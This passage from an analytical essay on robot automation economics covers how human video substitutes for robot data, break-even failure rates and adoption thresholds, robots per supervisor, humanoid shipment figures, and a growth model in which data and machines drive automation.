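| Human video, 100 hours | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
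| Human video, 5,000 hours | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| Robot data, 5,000 hours | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

On familiar tasks, interpolation suggests that about 1,500 hours of human video would match the 5,000 hours of robot data, so one hour of video was worth about three hours of robot data. On unfamiliar tasks, 100 hours of video beat 5,000 hours of robot data, so one hour of video was worth more than 50 hours of robot data.

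The second number mostly reflects how narrow the robot data were. They came from a limited set of laboratory scenes, and adding more of them did not consistently improve results on unfamiliar tasks. The video also contained about 45,000 movements in 100 hours, compared with 8,000 for the robots. However, these numbers are prediction errors, which can be misleading. On real robots, Ma and colleagues compared the video-trained model only with one that had no such initial training.

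*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested small amounts of training data on a real robot that had to put a croissant on a plate. Eight minutes of human video gave a better result than 30 minutes of teleoperation with a different learning method, so each minute of video replaced at least 3.75 minutes of teleoperation. With the same method, 30 minutes of teleoperation gave 65% success and eight minutes of video gave 57.5%, so each minute of video replaced less than 3.75 minutes. This was one easy task with 40 attempts per test.

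Human video is also cheaper to make. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), an hour of labour yielded about 14 minutes of demonstrations by teleoperation, which took two people, or about 45 minutes of human video, which took one. If each hour of video is worth three hours of robot data, an hour of labour spent on video yields about ten times as much effective data. A robot that records while doing paid work needs no such labour, but its data still has to compete with very cheap human video.

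### A minimum that nothing replaces

The exchange rates no longer hold when robot data become very scarce. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) varied the share of teleoperation data while keeping the total amount of data fixed. An equal mix of teleoperation and human data worked about as well as teleoperation alone, but with only 10% teleoperation the robot failed one of three tasks.

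Simulation has a similar limit. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), a humanoid learned a cup task best when 99% of the training examples came from simulation. Raising that share towards 99.9% reduced success from 95% to 60%.

The amount of matched data needed can be very small. *EgoScale* combined 20,854 hours of human video with about 50 hours of human recordings, made with the same cameras and gloves as the robot data, and four hours of robot data. The robot then learned to fold a shirt with 88% success from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It failed when either the large video collection or the small matched set was left out, so the two are complements even though the video collection is several hundred times larger.

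The average task score in *EgoScale* also kept rising with more video, from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000 hours, which corresponds to a β of about 0.29. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) asks how much of this gain depends on the robot's very human-like hand. A two-fingered gripper might improve less with more video.

Other experiments also found gains, some of them small, from adding one kind of data while keeping the robot data fixed. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports higher success at each of four steps from no human video to 7,831 hours. In *Nexus-VLA* (2026), quadrupling the human demonstrations raised success in simulation only from 77.2% to 80.5% (β = 0.11). In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, using 20 times as many simulated demonstrations raised a robot arm's success from 53% to 67% (β = 0.12). Low values would be expected if robot data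 were limiting the model, but they are also common when only one kind of data is involved.

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the largest mixing study, compared 89 models and found partly contrary evidence. Human video converted into a code of inferred movements helped only when robot data were scarce, and the benefit faded as robot data grew, as would be expected if the two were close substitutes. Written descriptions of the same kind of video did improve performance on new tasks, and combining several useful sources helped more than any one of them. No source made a significant difference on familiar tasks.

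The order of training also matters. All the models in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) used the same 80 robot demonstrations. Success was 45% with human data added, 55% with human and simulated data mixed together, and 75% with those sources used in stages. With 20 attempts per test, the standard error was about 11 points. *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) found the opposite for one object. Mixing simulated and real data gave 93.3% success, training on them in turn gave 76.7%, and real data alone gave 73.3%. An exchange rate therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

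Simulation may be more useful when robots practise in it instead of only copying recordings. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a robot used real demonstrations and simulated trial and error to learn to open a drawer. It performed at least as well as robots that had copied far more real demonstrations. Here computing power replaces human labour, a form of substitution that the Chinchilla law does not include.

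Many studies do not measure a rate of substitution. *DreamFAR* (2026) added 75 simulated demonstrations to 75 real ones and nearly doubled the result, to 63%. It did not test 150 real demonstrations, and the paper acknowledges that the experiment does not isolate the value of a simulated demonstration.

Almost all of these comparisons use teleoperation data, not the data a working fleet records. In the SOP experiment, a few hours of corrected practice helped more than many hours of demonstrations, so a fleet's most valuable data may be the records of its own mistakes. Human video cannot show how a particular robot fails, so it is probably a poorer substitute for fleet experience than these exchange rates suggest.

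### Data from outside the loop

An outside source of data is easy to add to the growth model. Let h be the effective data that a company obtains each year without using its fleet:

dD/dt = R^φ + h

A fleet that is 1% larger now raises the flow of data by φ percent times the fleet's share of that flow, R^φ/(R^φ + h). For a demand-led fleet with constant h, growth accelerates only if

φεη × (the fleet's share of new data) > 1

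Figure's figures for November give an idea of the size of this effect. Its platform for human video took in as much as 4,860 cameras running continuously, and it had built about 1,000 robots. Suppose, generously, that all of them record day and night. With φ = 1 and η = 0.2, the result depends on what an hour of video is worth:

| One hour of video equals | Fleet's share of new data | Lowest ε for acceleration |
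|---|---|---|
| No outside data | 100% | 5 |
| 0.1 robot hours | 67% | 7.4 |
| 1 robot hour | 17% | 29 |
| 3 robot hours | 6% | 78 |

With a demand exponent of 29, making robots 10% more useful would multiply the number of buyers by about 16. Figure's data loop therefore probably contributes very little to its growth at present. GEN-1 is an even clearer case, because Generalist AI trained it first on recordings of people and used only about one hour of robot data for each task.

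A constant h matters less as the fleet grows. Figure would get half of its new data from its robots once it had 4,860 of them, or about 14,600 if an hour of video is worth three robot hours. Ma and colleagues list a collection of a million hours of human activity, and 1,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would record two million hours annually. Much of that would be repetitive, but robot data is scarce now largely because few robots are working.

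If the outside source grows exponentially, it can stay ahead. Suppose h grows at a rate g_h. Below the threshold for acceleration, data then grow at the same rate, and the fleet grows at

- ε·η·g_h if buyers order the robots;
- η·g_h/(1−α) if robots build robots.

If h doubles every year, η = 0.2 and ε = 2, the fleet doubles every two and a half years. Without outside data, the same fleet would grow more slowly than linearly. Outside data therefore speed up growth while weakening the link from fleet to capability.

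This source is also limited, because it depends on people doing the work being filmed. A few billion people have jobs, so the number of cameras could grow several hundred thousand-fold from Figure's present level. If robots took over much of that work, there would be fewer people to film.

### Inputs that the loop can reproduce

A low σ does not stop growth if the loop can make more of every input. Von Neumann's economy of robots and factories had no substitution, since 400 robots without a factory could not make a single robot. It still grew by 50% a year, because robots built the missing factories. The loop can also make chips, power stations and machine tools, so a shortage of one changes what the economy builds next and slows growth temporarily.

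Land is different, and so is work that people must do themselves. Suppose robots and one fixed input build robots according to the CES function with equal weights. The fleet starts at 1, equal to the fixed input, and its initial growth rate before wear would double it in a year. Robots don't improve:

| σ between robots and the fixed input | Fleet after 10 years, no wear | After 20 years, no wear | Final size if a fifth wear out each year |
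|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 25 | 6 |
| 1 | 20 | 63 | 12 |
| 2 | 33 | 276 | 181 |
| No fixed input | 1,024 | about 1 million | no limit |

The production exponent α now changes as the fleet grows. It starts at 0.5, and by the time the fleet is ten times its initial size, it has fallen to 0.09 if σ = 0.5 or risen to 0.76 if σ = 2. If learning adds φη = 0.2, the fleet with σ = 2 passes the threshold for acceleration when it has grown 16-fold, whereas the fleet with σ = 0.5 gets further from the threshold as it grows. Better robots can relax the limit if they use the fixed input more productively, for example by installing solar panels that produce more power per hectare.

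Equal weights are a harsh assumption. Binder argues that minerals would not stop an industrial explosion because mining is only about 1% of output. With σ = 0.5 and a weight of 1% on a fixed input, raising all other inputs tenfold raises output 9.2-fold. Raising them a hundredfold raises output only 50-fold, and output can never grow more than a hundredfold, however much the other inputs grow. His argument is therefore strong for the first several doublings and weaker after that. However, minerals are not strictly fixed, since miners can usually extract more ore at a higher cost.

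Binder expects oil to be the only resource that runs truly short, once the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels, a fixed input, with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, which are reproducible, would slow growth. At today's production costs, the economy would then double in closer to two years than one.

Human work that production still requires is harder to replace. Workers freed by automation can move to the remaining tasks for a while, as in Binder's example of one task in twenty, but robots cannot increase the number of people. Whether an input counts as fixed also depends on the period. The supply of precision gearboxes is nearly fixed over a few months but easy to expand over several years.

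### Estimated and assumed elasticities

Few of the elasticities that matter for robot growth have a measurement behind them:

| Inputs | σ | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and data, language models | about 0.5–0.8 | Estimated from training runs, but sensitive to the formula |
| Model size and data, robot models | Probably below 1 | Inferred from language models and from small robot models that stop improving |
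| Human video and robot data | High for balanced mixes, low when robot data are very scarce | Inferred from mixing experiments; none fits a σ |
| Materials and machines in industry | 0 | Assumed in Binder's main estimate, which keeps the production methods of 2017 |
| Robots and human workers | Infinite after full automation | Assumed by Binder |

Binder acknowledges that assuming fixed production methods makes his growth rate too low. However, he also assumes perfect substitution for workers, which raises the rate by removing the input most likely to stop growth.

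Estimating the σ between human video and robot data would take fairly little compute. Videau and colleagues skipped most of the compute-intensive combinations of model size and data. They increased the data for small models and the model size for small datasets, and could still forecast the large runs well with about a tenth to a fifth of the compute. A robotics laboratory could vary hours of video and hours of robot data in the same way, provided it included enough robot data to stay above the minimum.

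## Capability thresholds, task coverage and demand for robots

An individual buyer's demand for robots can jump suddenly, whereas in the demand-led model a slightly better robot always finds slightly more buyers. A warehouse has no use for a robot that costs more than its workers, but once the robot costs less, it may want a hundred.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose that a person handles an item for $0.50, that a robot does it for $0.20, and that every item the robot drops or misplaces costs $15 to put right. If a share e of attempts fails, the robot's average cost per item is $0.20 + $15·e. The robot is worth using when this is below $0.50, that is, when

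e < (human cost − robot cost)/cost of a failure

The limit here is 0.30/15, or 2%. If people make mistakes too, their failure rate adds to the limit.

| Failure rate | Robot's cost per item, with failures | Saving per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.70 | −$1.20 |
| 3% | $0.65 | −$0.15 |
| 2% | $0.50 | 0 |
| 1% | $0.35 | $0.15 |
| 0.2% | $0.23 | $0.27 |

As the failure rate falls smoothly from 3% to 1%, the number of items handled correctly rises by only 2%. But the robot goes from losing 15 cents per item to saving 15 cents, so the warehouse goes from ordering no robots to ordering as many as it has work for.

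With an error exponent β, cutting failures from 10% to 2% takes 5^(1/β) times as much data. The next table compares this with two ways of raising the limit:

| | Limit | Data needed, β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | 25 times | 210 times | 9.8 million times |
| The robot's work is free | 3.3% | 9 times | 39 times | 59,000 times |
| A failure costs $5 | 6% | 2.8 times | 5.5 times | 165 times |
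| A failure costs $3 | 10% | no more | no more | no more |

At a low β, more data alone will rarely get a robot past its threshold. Cheaper hardware helps, but reducing the cost of each failure helps far more. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes how Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan calls for a person when it cannot handle an item. That call costs much less than a broken jar that nobody notices until the customer complains.

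The rule also explains why required success rates vary so much. If the saving is $0.30 per item, the success rates of 97% to 99.9% that Paxton gives in It Can Think correspond to failures costing $10 to $300 each. Xiaomi's nut-inserting robot took about four months to cut its failures by almost exactly as much as in the example. That would be very surprising if β were 0.1 and more data were the only cause.

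### From one threshold to an adoption curve

A badly folded towel costs a few seconds and a dropped engine part costs much more, so different tasks have different thresholds. *Task coverage* is the share of tasks whose thresholds robots have passed. Let A be capability, measured so that robots can do half of all tasks when A = 1. A convenient S-shaped formula is

coverage = A^k/(1 + A^k)

where a larger k means that the thresholds lie closer together. If every robot had a job to do, the demand exponent ε would be k·(1 − coverage). It would start at k and fall to zero as robots ran out of new tasks.

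In practice, people also buy robots to study them or show them off. Suppose that they want B such robots however capable the robots are, and that doing all the work would take N robots. Then the fleet is R = B + N·coverage, and

ε = k × (1 − coverage) × (share of the fleet that does work)

This exponent is small at first, because better robots bring in only a few new buyers compared with the display robots already sold. The table uses invented values of B = 10,000, N = 1 million and k = 8:

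| Capability | Task coverage | Fleet | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.07% | 10,700 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 13,900 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 26,500 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 101,000 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 311,000 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 510,000 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 96% | 972,000 | 0.3 |

With φ = 1 and η = 0.2, the demand-led condition φεη > 1 requires ε above 5. Here the condition holds while coverage rises from about 2% to 36%, and then fails. Over that stretch the fleet grows 13-fold and its data about ninefold, so the percentage growth rate of the data rises by only about 55% before it starts to fall. A forecaster who measured ε midway through and assumed it would stay constant would predict a blow-up.

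In many markets the condition may never hold. In the example, a 1.7-fold rise in capability takes coverage from 10% to 90%. If the same increase in coverage required much more than a twofold rise in capability, ε would never reach 5.

When reliability improves, useful output hardly changes as the failure rate falls from 3% to 1%, so η is tiny and ε is enormous. Only their product matters, and it equals β times the percentage by which the number of robots buyers want grows when the failure rate falls by 1%. With β = 0.2, the product exceeds 1 only if that 1% fall makes buyers want over 5% more robots.

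### When one task is missing

Most jobs consist of many tasks. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook, who is of little use if he follows only most of the steps in a recipe.

If each job has ten tasks with unrelated thresholds, and buyers want a robot only if it can do all ten, then robots that can do half of all tasks can do only 0.1% of jobs. At 90% task coverage they can do 35% of jobs, and at 99% they can do 90%. Each one percent increase in task coverage increases the number of jobs they can do by about ten percent, so demand stays low for a long time and then rises much more sharply than when tasks are sold separately. With k = 4 and tasks sold separately, ε never gets above about 3.3. With ten tasks per job and the same number of display robots, ε stays above 5 while the share of jobs robots can do rises from 0.4% to 25%.

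Economists have found similar jumps in models of AI at work. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show that firms may have to automate several tasks at once even if the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it, so the main gains arrive only when AI can do long runs of steps.

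A task that a robot can't do prevents a sale only if no person is available to do it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee explains that few factories need a humanoid because a simpler, cheaper machine can often do 90% of the task if a person puts the box of parts next to it.

Partial automation can be the cheapest choice even in the long run. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied 420 visual work tasks and used a survey of 3,778 experts to find how accurate an AI would have to be at each. The last few points of accuracy cost the most, so firms often do best to accept lower accuracy and leave the difficult cases to people. For a single firm, it pays to automate about 11% of this work, measured by wages. The share is much larger if many firms use the same system and split its development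 cost. These figures are for computer vision, but robot makers can also spread training costs over all their customers.

Partial automation makes the adoption curve less steep, because buyers do not have to wait until a robot can do the tenth task. It works well in a warehouse, where staff in the next aisle can do the remaining work, but badly in a remote mine (Lee's example), where someone has to be on site for the 1% of the work that the robot cannot do. A household robot that works while its owner is out has the same problem, unless someone can help it remotely.

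### Robots per supervisor

*Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can look after. It is roughly the time a robot works unaided divided by the time a person must then spend on it. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study with simulated robots in which returns diminished beyond about eight robots per person. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots could follow what 5 to 10 simulated drones were doing, but with more than that they mostly reacted to problems.

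Fan-out remains informative when success rates are close to 100%. Take again the robots that make 12 attempts an hour and need five minutes of a person's time after each failure, and suppose that this supervisor costs $30 an hour:

| Success rate | Robots per supervisor | Supervision cost per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | $3.00 |
| 99% | 100 | $0.30 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $0.03 |

The last step, to 99.9%, raises the success rate by less than one percentage point but lets each supervisor look after ten times as many robots. It saves only 27 cents an hour, so buyers may hardly notice. But it matters a great deal if people are the scarce input, because a million supervisors could look after 10 million robots at 90% success and a billion at 99.9%.

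The best real figures come from driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent, but many of those cars are parked or charging. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, so if the cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are moving at any moment, or 17 per agent. Rides are a less ambiguous measure, and Waymo provides about 34 per hour of an agent's time.

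Pony.ai, a Chinese competitor, went from 20 vehicles per remote assistant to 30 in a year, according to GMT8 Press' *Pony.ai (PONY.US)*. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one assistant for every three vehicles, so some of the improvement in China may be due to looser rules. Wang Haojun of Pony.ai, quoted by Longport, thinks the assistance ratio is the number to watch once there is no driver in the car to intervene.

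A company can also improve its ratio by answering calls faster or letting cars wait longer. The frequency of calls would show whether cars need less help, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven American companies the office asked refused to disclose it.

### Fourteen tasks in early 2026

Rivière and Denain's review, which they wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026, is the nearest thing to a measurement of task coverage. They judged the best available robot of any shape on each of 14 tasks:

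| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | Picking varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater, for example to inspect cables |
| Pilot | Delivering food; transporting a person through a large building |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
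| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots cover 2 of the 14 tasks, or 4 if pilots count. This share is not an estimate for the whole economy, because Rivière and Denain chose tasks that seemed important and had enough evidence, and the tasks differ hugely in value.

The reliability figures fit the break-even rule fairly well. Warehouse picking succeeds over 99% of the time, according to interviews with roboticists. The start-up Dyna Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Figure's humanoid sorted packages with 95% accuracy at about a quarter of a worker's speed, but had not yet done so commercially.

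Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. They think a bigger obstacle is that few robots had been shown to cope with new objects and places. A factory can arrange its work around a robot, but people will want a home robot to handle new items, such as saucepans, without retraining.

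These ratings are ten months old, and several are probably too low by now because robotics changes quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he badly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots beat his test within months, and they turned a key without the sense of touch he had expected the task to require. Their average success rate on the challenges was only about 52%, however, so a robot can pass such a test long before it is reliable enough to be worth buying.

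### Prices and payback

Rivière and Denain calculate that a $20,000 home robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit. If the robot could not clean the bathroom and the household kept half the cleaner's visits, payback would take 4.4 years. A task the robot cannot do therefore reduces sales even when a person can do it instead.

Four-legged robots offer some evidence on how buyers respond to price. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90%, with basic models at about $1,600, and that yearly production rose from a few thousand to about 81,000. If production started at 4,000, a tenfold price cut went with a 20-fold rise in sales. That implies a price elasticity of about 1.3, meaning that sales rose about 1.3% for each 1% cut in price. The estimate is very rough, because the cheap robots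 are not the same product and buyers also found new uses for them in inspection and security.

Price elasticity can be converted into ε. A robot that does 1% more work costs its owner 1% less per unit of work, which has the same effect on the amount of work wanted as a 1% price cut. But each unit of work then needs 1% fewer robots. So

ε = price elasticity − 1

which is 0.3 here, far below the 5 that the demand-led condition requires in the example. The adoption curve leaves this effect out, because it assigns one robot to each job however fast the robot is. If robots keep getting faster in a saturated market, ε falls below zero, and a better robot means a smaller fleet.

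Lack of ability probably holds humanoids back more than price does. The average humanoid cost about $46,000 in 2025, and some Chinese models cost less than $6,000, according to *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). Chan also cites a report describing Chinese humanoids as still far too expensive for widespread use, which may be true of the better ones. But a $6,000 robot that could do a Chinese factory worker's job would pay for itself within a year, so the cheap models must not be able to do it.

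### Who buys humanoids now

Denain and Rivière assume that a robot able to replace a worker at a fraction of the cost would face "nearly unlimited demand". No such robot exists yet. They write that most humanoids sold today go to research or marketing, since few can do useful work.

Sales figures support the second. The World Internet Conference (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy IDC that companies shipped over 18,000 humanoids in 2025, more than 85% of them for performances, education, research and exhibitions. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counts over 22,000:

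| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | over 60% |
| Serving and guiding customers | about 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% |

About 8,000 robots therefore went to customer service, factories and warehouses in six months, compared with at most about 2,700 for all practical uses in the whole of 2025. The two firms define their categories differently, but a difference this large probably reflects real growth. Shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter alone, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the increase, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Some of these uses, such as greeting visitors at a theme park, are arguably still for show.

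Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, estimates that "industrial and commercial" uses made up over 70% of shipments in the same half-year, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint puts manufacturing and warehouses at 18%, so "commercial" probably includes many robots that Counterpoint counts under entertainment.

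If about 40% of the fleet does practical work, ε in the adoption curve formula is about 40% of what it would be without the other robots. With k = 8 and low task coverage, ε is about 3. Robots bought for data production earn nothing from customers, but their recordings are used for training, so they contribute to the data loop before anyone has a use for the robots.

Orders from American companies are mostly promises of future purchases. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports, from a company filing, that Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, took in $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, to ship in 2027, from a single buyer with ties to the company. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company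 GXO may take up to 1,000 humanoids from Agility's competitor Apptronik over four years if trials succeed, which makes the rollout depend on a capability threshold.

Revenue is growing quickly at some Chinese humanoid companies. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, up from 1.05 billion in all of 2025, and that its competitor Unitree's revenue rose 56% in the first nine months. But many of the Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned firms, according to Chan. Some experts also think that factories can already build more humanoids than customers want. Matrix Robotics in Shanghai, for example, had about 1,000 orders and said it could deliver 5,000 robots this year.

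The assumption of nearly unlimited demand could still hold for a robot that can do most manual work. Billions of people do such work, and going from 40,000 humanoids to a billion would take more than 14 doublings. The assumption is much weaker for robots that can do only a few tasks, because each task needs only a limited number of robots.

Even a robot that works well may spread slowly. Six years ago Lee visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on a university campus, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare in most places. Lee suspects that margins are thin and that the robots need too much human labour to maintain. That labour is part of the robot's cost per item in the break-even rule, but a demonstration does not show it.

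## A complete economic model of data-driven automation

An adoption curve treats each task's threshold as fixed. But whether a robot is worth using also depends on wages and on what else the robot could be doing, and both change as automation spreads. Farboodi and colleagues model a whole economy in which prices, data and the set of automated tasks determine one another. The model's machines, which economists call capital, include computers and factories as well as robots.

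### Tasks, workers and machines

The economy makes one final good from a continuous range of tasks, and a CES function combines them. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, such as how well extra packing can make up for missing transport. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes:

y_i = ψ·l_i + f_i·D_i^η·k_i

Task i has output y_i, l_i assigned workers, k_i assigned machines and data D_i. A worker produces ψ units in any task. A machine produces f_i·D_i^η units in task i, where η is the data returns exponent, between 0 and 1, and f_i is larger for tasks in which data help more.

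Data are a by-product of work. Each unit of output adds one unit of data on the same task, whoever did the work:

dD_i/dt = y_i

Producers assign each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. If a worker costs $30 an hour and handles 60 items in that time, a machine that rents for $10 an hour takes over once it can handle 20. If demand for machines elsewhere pushes the rent up to $20, it has to handle 40. The *automation boundary*, γ, is the share of tasks that machines do. It can fall as well as rise, because it depends on prices as well as on machines' ability.

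### When automation becomes complete

The main result is that machines eventually do practically every task if σ is at most 1/η. With η between 0.1 and 0.4, that limit is between 2.5 and 10. Most economists would probably put σ between broad groups of tasks well below that, so the condition is easy to meet. Weaker returns to data make the condition easier to meet but also make automation much slower.

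The argument is simplest when tasks are complements (σ below 1). Suppose automation stopped at some boundary. People would still be adding data on the remaining tasks, so machines would become ever better at them. In the paper's phrase, labour "trains its own replacement". Meanwhile, the output of automated tasks would become so plentiful that an extra machine there would be worth almost nothing compared with a worker. Owners would then move machines into the remaining tasks, so automation could not have stopped there.

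When tasks are substitutes, an opposing force appears. Machines go where they are already good, and the work they do there adds yet more data. For two automated tasks, the model gives

y_i/y_j = (f_i/f_j)^σ·(D_i/D_j)^(ση)

The data ratio stops changing when it equals the output ratio, because both stocks then grow by the same percentage. Setting the two equal and solving gives

D_i/D_j = (f_i/f_j)^(σ/(1−ση))

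If data help twice as much in task i as in task j, and η is 0.3, the long-run ratios are:

| σ between tasks | Data, i to j | Machines, i to j |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.1 billion | 1 million |
| Above 3.33 | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, most of the machines go to the task they are worse at, which keeps the data fairly even. When σ is above 1/η, the data-rich task's lead keeps growing, and automation can stay partial if tasks differ enough. At σ = 4, for example, they differ enough if the tasks at the far end of the range benefit from data less than three-quarters as much as the average task. Farboodi and colleagues include σ = 1/η in the case of complete automation. That seems to be a mistake, since at that value their formula divides by zero and their argument for partial automation already applies.

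### Why the last tasks take so long

A symmetric version, in which all tasks are alike, shows how slow complete automation can be. Let ψ and every f_i be 1, with L workers and K machines. Every task then has the same output. Machines produce D^η·K in total and people produce L, so

Y = D^η·K + L

and the share of tasks that people do is

1 − γ = L/(L + D^η·K)

If K is fixed and machines already do most of the work, data D accumulate at a rate of about D^η·K. D therefore grows as t^(1/(1−η)), and people's share of tasks falls as t^(−η/(1−η)). Farboodi and colleagues prove the same exponent when tasks differ, as long as σ is below 1/η.

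| η | Time needed to halve people's share of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 512 times as long |
| 0.2 | 16 times |
| 0.3 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

With η = 0.2, if people still do 10% of tasks after 20 years, they do 5% after 320 years. Early progress can be much faster. In a simulation that starts with a large stock of data, the boundary advances steadily at first, and the slowdown becomes obvious only when machines do about 95% of tasks.

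In the symmetric version of the model, a worker always produces one unit of a task whose price never changes, so the wage stays constant while output rises without limit. In the general version, wages rise at first and then level off, unless σ is above 1/η and automation stays partial. In that case, wages keep rising because people keep some tasks permanently.

### Spillovers between tasks

The model so far assumes that data on one task are useless for every other. Farboodi and colleagues then let the effective data for each task be a weighted sum of the data on all tasks. If data can spill over from every task to every other in a limited number of steps, each with at least some minimum strength, automation becomes complete for any value of σ. Under this condition, no task can stay short of data forever while the rest of the economy accumulates them.

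In the simulations, spillovers raise the level of automation but do not speed it up in the long run. When tasks are complements, spreading the same amount of spillover over more tasks hardly matters, because data are already distributed fairly evenly. When tasks are close substitutes, spreading it more widely can make the automation boundary expand instead of shrink.

Spillovers matter more in the short run. Suppose the economy has a core of tasks with plenty of data, such as warehouse work, and a periphery with few, such as housework. Machines start in the core. If the core makes up a share *a* of tasks and machines there have productivity A, they move into the periphery once their productivity in it reaches

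(a·L/((1−a)·K))^(1/σ) · A^((σ−1)/σ)

Let the first factor be 1, and let core productivity rise from 4 to 16. With σ = 2, the required productivity rises from 2 to 4, because owners would rather keep their machines in the warehouse. With σ = 0.5, it falls from 0.25 to 0.06. By this formula, a more productive core raises the required productivity only if tasks are substitutes, though the paper describes a highly productive core as able to hold back the rest of the economy. If tasks are complements, cheaper warehouse work makes housework relatively more valuable, so owners move machines into it sooner.

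Evidence from robot experiments on the strength of spillovers is mixed. In Korniak and colleagues' simulations, practice helped with similar new tasks but not where tasks had little in common. The theorem requires only weak links between tasks, but if the links are very weak, the limit it describes could take centuries to reach. The model also omits negative spillovers, although pooling data from different robot bodies has sometimes made robots perform worse.

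### Market and planner

Producers in the model share all data freely, so nobody earns anything from the data their work adds. Farboodi and colleagues compare this market with a planner who maximizes output over time. For this comparison, they assume two groups of tasks that benefit equally from data, a fixed number of machines and no workers.

If one group starts with ten times as much data as the other and η = 0.2, the market gives the data-rich group 44% of machines at σ = 0.5 and 89% at σ = 5.5. The planner initially gives that group less than 44% in the first case and more than 89% in the second. When σ is below 1/η, putting extra machines in the data-poor group reduces output now but removes a bottleneck sooner. When σ is above 1/η, it is better to build on the data-rich group's lead. The market's allocation matches the planner's only at σ = 1/η.

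For complements, the planner may later switch back towards the data-rich group because the other group has caught up. In a simulation that includes workers, the planner's choice also speeds up automation.

This is an argument for subsidizing robots in homes and other places where data are scarce, but it is unclear how large the subsidy should be. A robot company that keeps its data private already has a reason to run a loss-making fleet to collect them. It ignores only the value of its data to others, whereas producers in the model ignore all of their data's future value.

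### Adding capital accumulation

Now let people invest a share s of output in new machines, while a share δ of machines wears out each year. In the symmetric economy,

- dD/dt = Y = D^η·K + L
- dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

The table shows output relative to its starting level, with η = 0.2. Either data and machines both start out growing at 10% a year, or only one grows and the other stays fixed. Wear and people's own output are small enough to ignore.

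| Year | Only data grow | Only machines grow | Both grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 20 | 244 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 55 | 15,600 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 148 | infinite |

With K fixed, data grow in proportion to D^η, which is slower than exponential. With D fixed, machines grow in proportion to their own number, which is exponential. When both grow, the proof of a blow-up takes three steps:

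1. People alone add data every year, so D eventually passes any level.
2. Once D^η is large, machines produce far more than they lose to wear. Each new unit of data then comes with almost s units of new capital, so K stays above some fixed multiple c of D.
3. Therefore dD/dt ≥ D^η·K ≥ c·D^(1+η).

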